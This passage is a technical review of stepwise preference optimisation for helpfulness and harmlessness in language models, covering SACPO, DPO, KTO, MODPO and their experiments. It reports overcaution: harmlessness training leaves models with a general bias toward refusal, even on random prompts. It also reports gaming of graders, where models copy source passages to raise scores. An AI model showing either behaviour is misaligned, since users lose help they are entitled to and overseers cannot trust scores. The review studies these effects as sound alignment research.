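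For each prompt, GPT-4 scored a model's answer and the starting model's answer side by side. These scores give the model's win rate against the starting model, whose own win rate is 50% by definition.

The helpfulness test used 129 ordinary requests from AlpacaEval, a public set of test prompts, and the harmlessness test used the 83 red-team prompts from the Safe RLHF study. Dai and colleagues had measured both qualities on the red-team prompts. Wachi and colleagues argue that this inflates the helpfulness scores of cautious models, because a judge who reads a safe answer to a dangerous question tends to rate it as helpful too. In early trials, GPT-4 rated their harmlessness-only model and one of the Safe RLHF models as more helpful than the researchers themselves did. They also point out that most real requests are benign, and red-team prompts can't show whether a model has become worse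 at answering those.

The harmlessness test also partly measures helpfulness. GPT-4 was instructed to favour answers that follow the user's instructions, and to expect safe answers to include additional helpful information. A bare refusal can therefore lose to a safe answer with more content.

### Win rates

The single runs and the Safe RLHF baseline scored as follows against the starting model:

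| Model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF, first release | 59.6% | 69.2% |
| DPO on helpfulness only, β = 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.0% |
| KTO on helpfulness only, β = 0.1 | 67.8% | 45.8% |
| DPO on harmlessness only, β = 0.01 | 60.5% | 81.1% |

The next table gives the two-step models' win rates, with helpfulness before the slash and harmlessness after it. The columns correspond to the coefficients of the second run.

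| Sequence | 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO helpfulness, DPO harmlessness | 62.7 / 79.3 | 68.5 / 80.5 | 72.2 / 69.7 | 73.1 / 57.2 |
| DPO helpfulness, KTO harmlessness | 49.8 / 45.4 | 47.9 / 49.1 | 55.6 / 53.0 | 66.0 / 52.4 |
| KTO helpfulness, DPO harmlessness | 59.5 / 85.6 | 72.5 / 78.9 | 68.1 / 73.0 | 73.4 / 67.6 |
| DPO harmlessness, DPO helpfulness | 42.8 / 69.6 | 63.8 / 76.1 | 67.2 / 73.8 | 67.2 / 80.7 |

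(The paper prints 0.05 for both of the last two entries in the bottom row. The second is presumably 0.1, the remaining value on its list.)

The first DPO run made the model much more helpful on ordinary requests, although its training data consisted largely of provocative questions. Harmlessness hardly changed. The second run, with a coefficient of 0.025, raised harmlessness from 49.0% to 80.5% but lowered helpfulness from 79.2% to 68.5%. That drop is more than a third of the helpfulness the first run had gained over the starting model, though Wachi and colleagues call this kind of loss slight.

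The harmlessness-only model is a control for measuring how much of the result depends on using two runs. It is about as safe as the two-step model at 0.025 but 8 points less helpful. At 0.01, the two-step model is only 2 points more helpful than the control, so most of the benefit of the first run is lost.

One sample prompt, which claimed that the crime rate of the poor is always high, shows what the second run changes. The helpfulness-trained model agreed that the rate is "indeed higher" and explained why at length. After the harmlessness run, the model still answered and described a correlation with poverty, but added that not everyone in poverty commits crimes and that education and other resources can lower the risk.

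### How firm the comparison with Safe RLHF is

Dai and colleagues released three models, beaver-7b-v1.0, v2.0 and v3.0, one for each round of data collection and training. SACPO used the same data as v1.0, while the two later models used more and better data. Wachi and colleagues conclude that SACPO beats Safe RLHF on both helpfulness and harmlessness, but the win rates in their appendix cover only v1.0. The DPO-DPO sequence at 0.025 is ahead of v1.0 by 9 points on helpfulness and 11 on harmlessness.

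The paper also reports Elo scores, which rate models by their results against one another, with the starting model fixed at 1,000. Three of the four sequences score higher than both the starting model and v1.0, the exception being the one that ends with KTO.

As a significance test, GPT-4 graded every answer three times, and the standard deviation was mostly around one percentage point or less. This measures only how consistently GPT-4 grades the same answers, and leaves out variation from the choice of prompts and differences between training runs. If each comparison is a plain win or loss, a win rate of 70% has a standard error of about 4 points with 129 prompts and 5 points with 83. The KTO-DPO row also suggests some noise from training, since helpfulness falls from 72.5% to 68.1% and then rises to 73.4% as the coefficient increases. The lead over v1.0 is therefore probably real, but differences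 of two or three points between settings mean little.

### Two results that the theory did not predict

KTO worked as the first step but failed as the second. At a coefficient of 0.01, the DPO-KTO model did worse on both tests than the helpfulness-only model and no better than the starting model. Wachi and colleagues guess that KTO is unsuitable for safety training but do not identify the reason. KTO gave good safety results in a later experiment on another model, described below, so the failure may be due to this setup.

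Surprisingly, training on harmlessness first and then on helpfulness at 0.01 also gave a helpfulness win rate of only 42.8%, below the starting model. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the network can't represent the ideal policy, or that DPO didn't reach it.

However, most entries in the top and bottom rows are not like-for-like tests of order, because the theory requires each objective to keep its own coefficient when the order changes. Only one pair of settings does this, with 0.1 for helpfulness and 0.01 for harmlessness. With these coefficients, helpfulness first gives 62.7 / 79.3 and harmlessness first gives 67.2 / 80.7. These gaps are within the sampling error, so the one fair comparison is consistent with the theory. The failed run used 0.01 for both objectives, a combination that was not tested in the other order. Its failure looks more like damage from a weak KL penalty than an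 effect of order.

### Repeats and a closer look at safety

Wachi and colleagues repeated the DPO-DPO sequence on two other models. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 100,000 samples from HH-RLHF, then ran DPO on that dataset's helpfulness comparisons and again on its harmlessness comparisons. Unlike the Alpaca experiment, this one could test the claim that the two datasets need not share prompts. The helpfulness run made the model much less harmless. The harmlessness run then made it much more harmless and slightly less helpful.

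The other repeat used PKU-SafeRLHF-30K and Pythia-6.9B, a model with a different architecture. The first run again reduced harmlessness considerably, which it had not done to Alpaca on similar data. The second run restored harmlessness and slightly increased helpfulness. The starting model, as well as the labels, therefore affects how much the objectives conflict.

A win rate measures a model's safety only relative to Alpaca, which is not a demanding standard. The same group therefore used an absolute measure in *Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (Tran, Wachi and colleagues, 2025). They gave the SACPO and Safe RLHF models 4,488 red-team prompts, 68 from each of 66 categories, and had two safety classifiers judge the answers. Both methods had improved safety overall, but most of the models were still weak in some categories, especially adult content.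 Only beaver-7b-v2.0 was safe enough in every category, and it was less helpful than the starting model on ordinary requests. GPT-4 had overrated this same model on red-team prompts, so the result supports the case for separate prompt sets.

Tran and colleagues then trained new two-step models to close the gap. A smaller β/λ made answers in the adult category safer but often less helpful, and combined with long training it sometimes produced garbled text. They also removed the 577 of 26,872 training pairs in which a classifier rated the supposedly safer answer as clearly less safe. This raised safety at the same settings, but the models stayed on about the same Pareto front.

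Part of the lost helpfulness came from a general tendency to refuse. After the harmlessness run, words that typically open a refusal had become more likely even when the prompt was a string of random tokens. The ideal harmlessness run in the three-answer example above shifted probability only according to how safe an answer was, but the trained network had also learned to favour refusal regardless of the question. Deleting nearly 2,000 training answers that began with such words did not remove the bias. Tran and colleagues had more success measuring the bias on random prompts and subtracting it during text generation, which raised one model's helpfulness win rate from 59% to 67% and kept the model safe.

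Other groups have used SACPO as a baseline. Du and colleagues report that their method outperforms SACPO and roughly matches its weight-merging variant. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* compares its own method with SACPO on 1,172 prompts and finds that they give a similar number of safe answers, but that the average helpfulness score is about 0.43 for SACPO and 0.62 for the new method. The overall ranking favours the new method because it uses that method's own cost model and the λ of 20 from its training.

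### Safety training on models that others have aligned

Many developers need only the second run, because they start from a released model that already follows instructions. In *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety*, Alami, Almansoori and colleagues (2025) started from a version of Falcon 11B fine-tuned on conversations and trained it on 47,077 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, with the safer answer preferred. They compared DPO, KTO and nine other losses, using the classifier Llama Guard 3 to judge the answers.

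| Falcon 11B | Safe answers, plain prompts | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 64.42% | 45.60% |
| After DPO | 99.30% | 1.04% |
| After KTO | 98.67% | 1.11% |

The attacks included misleading text around a harmful request, altered words, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safety training). KTO did almost as well as DPO, although it failed on Alpaca. But a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on both measures, and none of the tests checked for needless refusals.

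Alami and colleagues ran six benchmarks to check whether the training had reduced general performance. After DPO, three scores rose slightly and three fell: following precise instructions from 0.387 to 0.373, multi-step reasoning from 0.425 to 0.400, and competition mathematics from 0.012 to 0.004. In discussing these results, they describe general performance as preserved, but in their conclusion they warn of a decline, especially in mathematics. For DPO, the figures fit the first description better, because a model that solves about 1% of the problems has almost no mathematical ability to lose. With IPO, a related loss function, the instruction-following score fell much further, to 0.274.

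Wachi and colleagues list the size of their models, 7 billion parameters, as a limitation. Later work on larger models mainly tests the second run. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) added a DPO safety run to Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen 2.5 (7B and 72B), which their makers had already trained with DPO. For each model, they collected harmful requests that it had answered unsafely. They used its unsafe answer as the rejected one and a safe answer from another model as the preferred one.

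Training on about 2,000 examples reduced the success rate of attacks by 10% to 30%, at a cost of $3 for the 8B models and $20 for the 72B model. The test used topics and attack styles absent from training, so the models had not just memorised the attacks. The effect varied strongly with model size and family. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues checked Llama Guard 3 against human raters on 1,000 answers. It agreed with them 77.67% of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with one another. With a judge of that accuracy, the gap between 98.67% and 99.30% on Falcon is too small to rank the losses.

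Newer experiments on smaller models differ on whether safety training weakens other abilities. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that a Mistral model's average utility score fell from 48.32% to 41.45% after DPO, although safety improved. The paper also proposes a modified loss function that preserves more of the utility. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) found no such decline in mathematics with its own variant of DPO. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 71.19% on school-level word problems before safety training and 72.71% after.

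The safety gain from the same labels varies just as widely. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) ran ordinary DPO on the harmlessness labels of PKU-SafeRLHF and tested the models on harmful instructions. Llama 3 8B gave safe answers 78.3% of the time, but Mistral 7B only 45.2%. A DPO variant that improves how the model begins its answers raised the Mistral figure to 82.1%, plausibly because the first few words often determine whether the model refuses or complies.

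## What the second step does to the first objective

According to Theorem 1, a harmlessness run doesn't change the relative probabilities of equally safe answers. If all the likely answers to a question about French verbs are equally harmless, the run should therefore leave their relative probabilities as the helpfulness run set them. Losing some helpfulness on dangerous questions is part of the intended trade-off, but losing it on ordinary questions wouldn't make the answers any safer.

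In practice, models do lose some helpfulness. SACPO's win rate on ordinary requests dropped, and Tran and colleagues found a general tendency to refuse. Training on a finite set of preference pairs can miss the theorem's optimum in several ways.

### Behaviour outside the training pairs

In theory, DPO and RLHF share the same KL penalty, but they apply it differently. PPO penalises drift from the reference model on answers that the current policy has just generated. The DPO loss contains log ratios only for the answers in the dataset, so it does not penalise drift on other answers.

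*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses an example with three possible answers to show that DPO can fit the preference data closely and still have an infinite KL divergence from the reference policy. The reference policy gives only the first two answers any probability, so the preference data contain only those two. If the implicit reward DPO learns for each is too low by a small error e, and the normalising constant is 1, their probabilities add up to exp(−e/β) and the third answer gets the rest. With β = 0.1, the third answer gets about 10% when e is 0.01 and 63% when e is 0.1. The KL divergence is infinite in both cases because the reference policy never produces that answer.

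Song and colleagues prove that if an RLHF reward model only outputs scores between −R and R, the policy's KL divergence from the reference is at most 2R/β. This limit is loose (100 for R = 5 and β = 0.1) but finite. Real language models give every answer some tiny probability, so the divergence is never literally infinite in practice. However, the error bound for DPO grows with the largest ratio between any policy's probability for an answer and the reference's, which can be enormous, while the bound for RLHF depends only on policies near the reference.

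The drift also shows up in experiments. Song and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise text, once with DPO and once with their own method, HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on freshly sampled answers. The KL divergence from the reference model was 69 after DPO and 49 after HyPO, and HyPO also had the higher win rate, 50.5% against 44.4%. They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, which its makers had already aligned, with both methods. DPO lowered its average score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, while HyPO left it at 8.09. Both methods improved the model's win rate on AlpacaEval.

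In stepwise alignment, the second run's pairs may come entirely from red-team conversations. The loss then has no term for ordinary requests, such as writing an email, and the model's answers to them change only because the same weights produce all its answers. Song and colleagues' theorem is about answers missing from the data rather than prompts, but in both cases the penalty doesn't cover what is missing. A natural fix would be to sample answers to ordinary requests during the harmlessness run and penalise their drift from the helpfulness-trained model. Song and colleagues' HyPO experiments covered only one objective at a time.

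### When both answers become less likely

DPO can move probability to the wrong responses even on the pairs it is trained on, since its loss can fall while both answers in a pair become less likely. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* and study where the lost probability goes.

In the first experiments, models trained on a single prompt with one-word answers. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 during training, and "Yes" became much more likely. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, with most of the lost probability going to variants of "Yes". Only the first result is harmful, although the loss fell in both cases.

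A language model scores each possible next word by comparing its internal state with a vector for that word. A DPO step moves the state along the difference between the preferred word's vector and the rejected word's. If the two words are similar, most of what their vectors share cancels, and the step may raise the score of an unrelated or opposite word the most.

Song and colleagues give an example of this effect, simplified here. Suppose a model can give three answers, and its score for the middle one is always the average of the other two. All three start with a probability of one third. The data contain only the first and middle answers, and annotators prefer the middle one. If training raises the middle answer's log probability by one unit relative to the first, the third answer's must rise by one unit relative to the middle. The new probabilities are 9%, 24% and 67%, so the preferred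 answer has become less likely. This helps if the third answer is better still, and Song and colleagues argue that DPO needs such extrapolation to find good answers that are missing from the data. But if the first answer is a blunt refusal, the middle one a polite refusal and the third full compliance, safety training has made the model less safe by doubling the probability that it complies.

Razin and colleagues saw something similar when they trained two aligned models to refuse unsafe requests. For each prompt, they sampled two answers from the model being trained and marked refusals as preferred. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the prompts, and a reward model then chose which one to prefer. After DPO, the refusal rate of Llama 3 8B Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma 2B from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar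 on held-out prompts.

To find the pairs responsible, Razin and colleagues add up the network's internal states over each answer, giving a vector H₊ for the preferred answer and H₋ for the rejected one. Their similarity score is the inner product of H₊ and H₋ minus the squared length of H₊. Pairs with high scores caused the most displacement. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, after correcting for answer length, made refusals rise instead of fall. Adding a term that directly rewards the preferred answer also raised refusals, but by less.

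This matters for anyone who adds a harmlessness run to an already cautious model, since two answers sampled from such a model will often be alike. It also helps explain why the safety runs by Alami and colleagues and by Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues went well, since they paired a safer answer with a less safe one. Razin and colleagues likewise saw no displacement when they used human-labelled answers from many models.

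### Labels that leave no room for doubt

Clear-cut pairs also have a drawback. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a preference rate of 80% corresponds to a score gap of 1.4, a rate of 99% to 4.6, and a rate of 99.99% to 9.2. A rate of 100% needs an infinite gap. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) points out that the optimal policy then gives the rejected answer zero probability for every value of β, so raising the KL penalty has no effect on that pair.

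Small samples make this worse, because labels can look unanimous when opinion isn't. If 80% of people prefer an answer, three annotators will all choose it about half the time, and a single annotator's label can't show any disagreement. A network that learns from many similar pairs will average out some of this sampling error, but a long training run can still fit individual labels. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because its reward model, in practice, doesn't fit the labels perfectly and so never outputs the extreme scores. DPO has no separate reward model to limit the policy in this way.

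Their remedy, IPO, rewards the preference probability, which can't exceed 1, so the KL penalty remains effective. But Song and colleagues prove that IPO, like DPO, can fail on answers outside the data, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too.

Of the two objectives, the one with the more clear-cut labels therefore gets larger implicit rewards and can dominate the other even when their coefficients are equal (λ = 1).

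### Eight two-step runs compared

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, measured these effects on four datasets, training models on two objectives from each dataset in both orders. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, here about 1% of the model's size. Each run made one pass through at most 9,000 preference pairs, and the model from the first run was the reference for the second.

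The datasets differ in how their objectives relate. In HH-RLHF, helpfulness and harmlessness share fewer than 1% of their prompts, and no pair has opposite labels. The PKU-SafeRLHF pairs often pit a refusal against a plainly unsafe answer. Bhandari and colleagues built pairs for verbosity and for coherence from HelpSteer2, a set of answers rated on several qualities. They took instruction-following and honesty, which tend to favour the same answers, from UltraFeedback, another rated set.

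The paper reports two measures, both relative to the original model, which puts both runs on the same scale. The *margin* is β times the growth in the gap between the log probabilities of the preferred and the rejected answer. The *accuracy* is the share of held-out pairs whose gap has grown, so the original model scores 50%.

The study's data can also be used to test the theory, which the paper does not do. All runs used β = 0.3, so λ = 1 in either order. Tamine and colleagues' result then implies that each dataset adds a fixed amount to an answer's log probability, whatever the starting point. The first objective's final margin should therefore equal its margin after the first run plus the margin on the same pairs after training the original model on the other objective alone. Bhandari and colleagues measured both margins, and the table adds them up.

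| Dataset and order | First objective's margin after run 1 | Effect of the other objective alone | Sum | Measured after run 2 | Accuracy, run 1 → run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, helpful then harmless | 0.731 | −0.508 | 0.223 | 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless then helpful | 0.925 | −0.362 | 0.563 | 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HelpSteer2, verbosity then coherence | 4.048 | −0.363 | 3.685 | 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
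| HelpSteer2, coherence then verbosity | 0.925 | −0.005 | 0.920 | 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, helpful then harmless | 0.622 | 0.761 | 1.383 | 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, harmless then helpful | 14.071 | 1.318 | 15.389 | 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
| UltraFeedback, instructions then honesty | 8.195 | 6.152 | 14.347 | 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback, honesty then instructions | 5.331 | 7.471 | 12.802 | 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

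As the second step on HH-RLHF, harmlessness training reduced the helpfulness margin by 69%, and helpfulness training reduced the harmlessness margin by 24%. Harmlessness training lowers the helpfulness margin by 0.508 when it starts from the original model and by 0.503 when it starts from the helpfulness-trained one. This suggests that the second run has about the same effect from either starting point, and that the model keeps what it learned in the first run rather than forgetting it.

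The problem on HH-RLHF, then, is that training on red-team conversations changes preferences between answers to ordinary requests at all. Part of the change may be legitimate, if some of the more helpful answers are riskier. The rest is extrapolation from pairs that contain no ordinary requests, as expected from the argument about coverage. Coherence is the clearest exception to the sums. Verbosity training should have left it almost unchanged, but it fell by 0.205. This could be real interference or noise, since there were 422 test pairs and only one training run per setting.

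On PKU-SafeRLHF, where the labels are very clear, the harmlessness margin is 14.07, more than 20 times the helpfulness margin. As a score gap, it would mean odds of over a million to one, far more certainty than annotators show when they label such pairs. Later helpfulness training did not reduce it. In the opposite order, harmlessness training doubled the average helpfulness margin but lowered helpfulness accuracy by almost 10 points. This can happen because harmlessness training alone orders only 51.4% of the helpfulness pairs correctly, little better than chance, but with large score gaps. Adding these to the small gaps from helpfulness training reverses many of them, while a few large gains raise the average. Accuracy is therefore the more reliable measure here.

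With UltraFeedback there is nothing to protect. Training on instruction-following alone brings honesty to 84.3% accuracy, and the second run improves both.

### Changes in individual pairs, and the gradients

Because averages can hide large shifts in both directions, Bhandari and colleagues also compared the average log probability per token of the two answers in each pair, before and after the second run. When harmlessness followed helpfulness on HH-RLHF, 39.3% of the helpfulness pairs improved and the rest got worse. The quarter of pairs on which the model had been most confident lost 0.093 on average, while the least confident quarter lost nothing. On UltraFeedback, about 80% of pairs improved, and the most confident quarter gained the most.

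How much a model appears to forget depends on the measure, because the per-token measure doesn't always agree with the margin. For verbosity, 60.9% of pairs improved per token although the margin fell, possibly because a per-token average removes the effect of length, which matters a great deal for that objective.

Bhandari and colleagues found that the gradients of the two objectives were nearly at right angles. The cosine between them ranged from −0.007 to +0.028, where 0 means a right angle and −1 means direct conflict. If the gradients had pointed in opposite directions, methods that adjust conflicting gradients would have been the obvious remedy. They conclude that drift or unequal signal strength is a more likely cause of the second step's effect on the first objective, and call the evidence suggestive.

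The cosine of −0.007 between the two objectives' gradients is weaker evidence against a conflict than it looks. Two random directions among 84 million parameters would typically have a cosine of about 0.0001 in magnitude, so −0.007 may still reflect some conflict. Noise from small batches also pushes the cosine towards zero, even when both batches have the same objective.

Bhandari and colleagues also report that the second run moved the LoRA matrices at right angles to their position after the first run. But that position, measured from zero, has a length between 48.8 and 49.4 on every dataset, and LoRA's usual random starting values alone would have a length of about 48.9. The comparison is therefore mostly with random starting values, so we would expect right angles whether or not the second run undid the first.

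### Retention in text that models write

The study's main limitation is that it scores fixed pairs of answers by their log probability and does not evaluate text that the models generate. With likelihood displacement, a harmlessness margin can rise from 14 to 17 while a third, harmful answer becomes more likely than either answer in the pair. Likewise, a lower helpfulness margin doesn't necessarily mean that the model writes worse emails. The results also come from one model and one random seed.

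Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, judged the behaviour that models generated. He ran DPO for safety and helpfulness in both orders on four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, using 144 simulated tasks in which the model acts through tools. A safe agent rarely has to refuse in these tasks. When a user asks for help freeing disk space, for example, it checks before deleting important files. Other language models graded each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and separately for helpfulness. Plaut kept half of the tasks out of training and never tested a model with the same grader that had labelled its training data.

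In Plaut's experiment, 84% of the safety gain survived helpfulness training, which he had expected to undo it. By his measure, if safety training alone gave a score of 2 and helpfulness training alone gave 1, a model trained on safety and then helpfulness would score 1.84. The helpfulness run had a much smaller effect than the safety run throughout. This resembles Bhandari and colleagues' result on PKU-SafeRLHF, where the objective with the stronger signal also survived.

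Models that retained more of the first objective tended to do worse on the second. Across all of Plaut's training configurations, safety and helpfulness scores lay close to a single downward-sloping line (R² = 0.77). Training on the average of the two scores in one run gave another point on that line, even though the training data included attempts that did well on both. So at least in this setting, training the objectives one after the other did not cause the conflict between them.

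Other work finds that models lose safety easily, but mostly after ordinary fine-tuning rather than DPO. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety as an earlier task that fine-tuning on a user's data erodes, because that training minimises only the loss on the new data. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites a study by Ung and colleagues in which safety suffered more when task training followed safety training than in the reverse order. Ordinary fine-tuning has no reference policy or KL penalty, so these results may overstate the risk to safety from a second DPO run.

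A direct way to protect the first objective is to keep some of its data in the second run. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained on six preference datasets in sequence, including both halves of HH-RLHF. After each dataset, they added 20% of its pairs to a store of limited size and mixed the store into the next run. They also multiplied the DPO loss by (1 − σ(m))², where m is the gap in implicit reward between the two answers. This factor falls from 0.25 when there is no gap to 0.014 when the gap is 2, so pairs the model has already learned have little further influence.

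A third component shrinks the part of each update that overlaps with earlier ones. Li and colleagues report that the whole method retains earlier preferences better than existing approaches. Replay provides coverage that training on harmlessness alone lacks, but it requires the first dataset, so it can't be used with many downloaded models.

### Which objective to train first

The best order is better judged by the final model than by retention figures, which compare a model with its own earlier stage. On HH-RLHF, training harmlessness first gave final accuracies of 57.8% for helpfulness and 61.4% for harmlessness, against 55.4% and 59.7% in the other order. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the figures were 58.7% and 95.9%, against 57.4% and 95.4%. Training harmlessness first was therefore slightly better on both objectives in both datasets, as it was in the one comparison with matched coefficients in the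 SACPO experiment.

Three small leads in the same direction are only weak evidence. An accuracy near 57% on 1,000 test pairs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and repeating the training could shift the result further. On HelpSteer2, each attribute did 3 to 4 points better when it came last. The evidence fits the theoretical claim that order matters little when each objective keeps its own coefficient. It doesn't cover a badly chosen coefficient, which probably caused the one failed harmlessness-first run in the SACPO experiment.

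A developer who can choose the order therefore has a weak reason to train harmlessness first. A downloaded model has usually been trained for helpfulness already, so harmlessness comes second. In that case, the preference pairs deserve more attention than the order. Each pair should contrast a clearly safe answer with a clearly unsafe one, and some pairs should involve ordinary requests so that the model also learns when not to refuse.

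## Adding a margin to the loss to protect the other objective

At the start of a plain second DPO run, every pair has the same weight, whether or not it conflicts with what the model learned in the first run. Two other methods can correct this without the first dataset, which replay needs. They use only a score for the first objective, which they insert into the DPO loss as a *margin term*. A new pair then counts for more if its preferred answer has the higher score, and for less if its rejected answer does.

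### The MODPO loss

Zhou and colleagues call their method multi-objective direct preference optimisation (MODPO). It has the same goal as multi-objective RLHF, a weighted sum of scores, but needs no reinforcement learning. Write r₁ for the objective to protect and r₂ for the objective that the new preference pairs are about. The goal is then to maximise the composite score

s(x,y) = (1 − w) · r₁(x,y) + w · r₂(x,y)

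minus the usual KL penalty. From the DPO derivation, the optimal policy π* satisfies s = β · log(π*/π_ref) + β · log Z(x). Solving for r₂ gives

r₂(x,y) = (β/w) · log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) − ((1 − w)/w) · r₁(x,y) + (β/w) · log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the gap in r₂ between the preferred answer y_w and the rejected answer y_l, so the term with Z(x) cancels again. (The subscript in y_w still means "winner" and has nothing to do with the weight w.) To keep the formulas short, write

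D(π, π′) = log(π(y_w|x)/π′(y_w|x)) − log(π(y_l|x)/π′(y_l|x))

for how much more strongly π favours the preferred answer than π′ does. In this notation the ordinary DPO loss is −E[log σ(β · D(π_θ, π_ref))]. The MODPO loss is

L = −E[log σ((β/w) · D(π_θ, π_ref) − m)], with m = ((1 − w)/w) · (r₁(x,y_w) − r₁(x,y_l))

The loss replaces DPO's coefficient β with β/w and subtracts the margin m. With more than two objectives, the coefficient is β/w_k, where w_k is the weight of the objective that the pairs are about, and the margin is the sum of the other objectives' weighted score gaps, divided by w_k.

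The developer first trains or downloads a model that scores r₁, then trains the policy on the pairs for r₂, once for each value of w, using the same scoring model. The new loss takes two more lines of code than DPO's.

Zhou and colleagues also describe using the loss without real preference pairs, by labelling pairs of answers at random. Random labels imply no difference in score, so the margin is the only training signal and, with both weights set to 1, the loss is lowest when the implicit reward gap equals the margin.

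### One pair in numbers

Suppose a user asks a dangerous question, and an annotator judging only helpfulness prefers a detailed answer to a refusal. The detailed answer scores 3 points lower than the refusal on harmlessness, the objective to protect. With β = 0.1 and w = 0.5, the coefficient is 0.2 and the margin is −3.

At the start of training, D is zero. Ordinary DPO with the same coefficient would give this pair a weight of 0.2 · σ(0) = 0.2 · 0.5. MODPO gives it 0.2 · σ(−3) = 0.2 · 0.047, less than a tenth as much. The effect is the same as if the policy already preferred the detailed answer by 3 points. If the more helpful answer were instead 3 points *safer*, the weight would be 0.2 · 0.953, almost twice the ordinary value.

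The margin can reverse which answer training favours. Say 88% of annotators find the detailed answer more helpful, which corresponds to a gap of 2 in r₂. The loss is lowest when 0.2 · D + 3 = 2, so D = −5, and the trained policy moves towards the refusal. The gap in the composite score is 0.5 · 2 + 0.5 · (−3) = −0.5, and dividing it by β also gives −5.

This reversal depends on the 12% of annotators who chose the refusal. Their labels have a margin of +3 and about 20 times the weight of the majority's labels, which is enough to outweigh the majority. If every annotator prefers the detailed answer, no labels push the model towards the refusal, and the margin only slows the drift towards harmful detail. So MODPO doesn't remove the problem with unanimous labels described above.

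### MODPO against multi-objective RLHF

The main safety test started from Alpaca-7B, as the SACPO experiment did, and used 10,000 examples from BeaverTails. The preference pairs were for helpfulness and the margin was for harmlessness, so a larger w here means more weight on helpfulness. Zhou and colleagues first trained a policy on harmlessness with DPO and used its implicit reward as the margin. This policy was also their model for w = 0, the lowest of the six values they tested between 0 and 1.

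The MODPO paper compared its method with multi-objective RLHF and with *loss weighting*, which runs DPO once on both sets of pairs and uses w to weight each set's loss. The first round used synthetic feedback from two public scoring models, one for usefulness and one for harm. These scoring models relabelled the pairs and later graded the trained models' answers. The test therefore had a known right answer, but the scoring models defined it, rather than people.

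At both β = 0.1 and β = 0.5, MODPO's Pareto front was at least as good as that of multi-objective RLHF. MODPO was generally better on helpfulness but slightly worse on harmlessness. Zhou and colleagues suggest that harmlessness is easy for reinforcement learning because a model can achieve it by refusing. At β = 0.1, both methods moved about equally far from the starting model for a given score. At β = 0.5, MODPO had a clearer lead but also moved somewhat further from the starting model.

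MODPO beat loss weighting at both settings. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to MODPO learning one objective at a time, while loss weighting learns from two noisy sets of labels at once.

The second round used the original human labels, and all the test prompts were red-team prompts. GPT-4 judged harmlessness, but GPT-3.5 judged helpfulness because OpenAI's content policy did not allow GPT-4 to rate how helpful answers to such prompts were. MODPO again had a better front than multi-objective RLHF. However, the helpfulness judge had instructions to ignore harm, so with these prompts the results mainly show how well w controls compliance with dangerous requests.

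The other task was long-form question answering, in which a model answers from a passage of Wikipedia text. The dataset contains overall preferences and marks three kinds of error: irrelevant or repetitive text, wrong or unverifiable facts, and missing information. Zhou and colleagues used the overall preferences as the training pairs and took the margin from a public scoring model for one kind of error at a time. MODPO beat multi-objective RLHF in all three combinations at a similar distance from the starting model. Its lead was clearest for relevance and facts, where the scoring models output only +1 or −1 for each part of a sentence, which may make reinforcement learning noisier. MODPO also led in tests with three objectives.

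These scores come from the same models that guided training, so a policy can raise them without writing better answers. In some samples with a high weight on facts or completeness, the model copied passages from the source text.

Training one model took much less computing time with MODPO:

| GPU hours per model | MODPO | Multi-objective RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 4.0 | 13.8 |
| Long-form question answering | 9.4 | 34.0 |

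The figures differ by a factor of about 3.5, and the total difference grows with each additional weight a developer wants a model for. They leave out the scoring models, which either method can reuse across weights.

Zhou and colleagues also tried changing which objective supplied the margin and replacing the implicit reward with an ordinary reward model. No variant was consistently better.

### Which labels MODPO needs

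Wachi and colleagues say that SACPO is more flexible than MODPO. They state that MODPO needs a dataset whose answers cover both reward and safety for each prompt, and must use the same algorithm for both objectives.

The first requirement is too strict, because the loss uses preference labels for r₂ only. For the other objective, it uses the scores r₁(x,y_w) and r₁(x,y_l), which the scoring model can compute for any two answers. That model can be trained on different prompts or labels from different annotators, or it can be a publicly released one. So a person has to label each pair for only one objective. In the BeaverTails experiment each pair happened to have both labels, which may explain the claim.

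The question-answering experiment also contradicts the second requirement. Two of its margins came from error classifiers, not from DPO or any other preference training.

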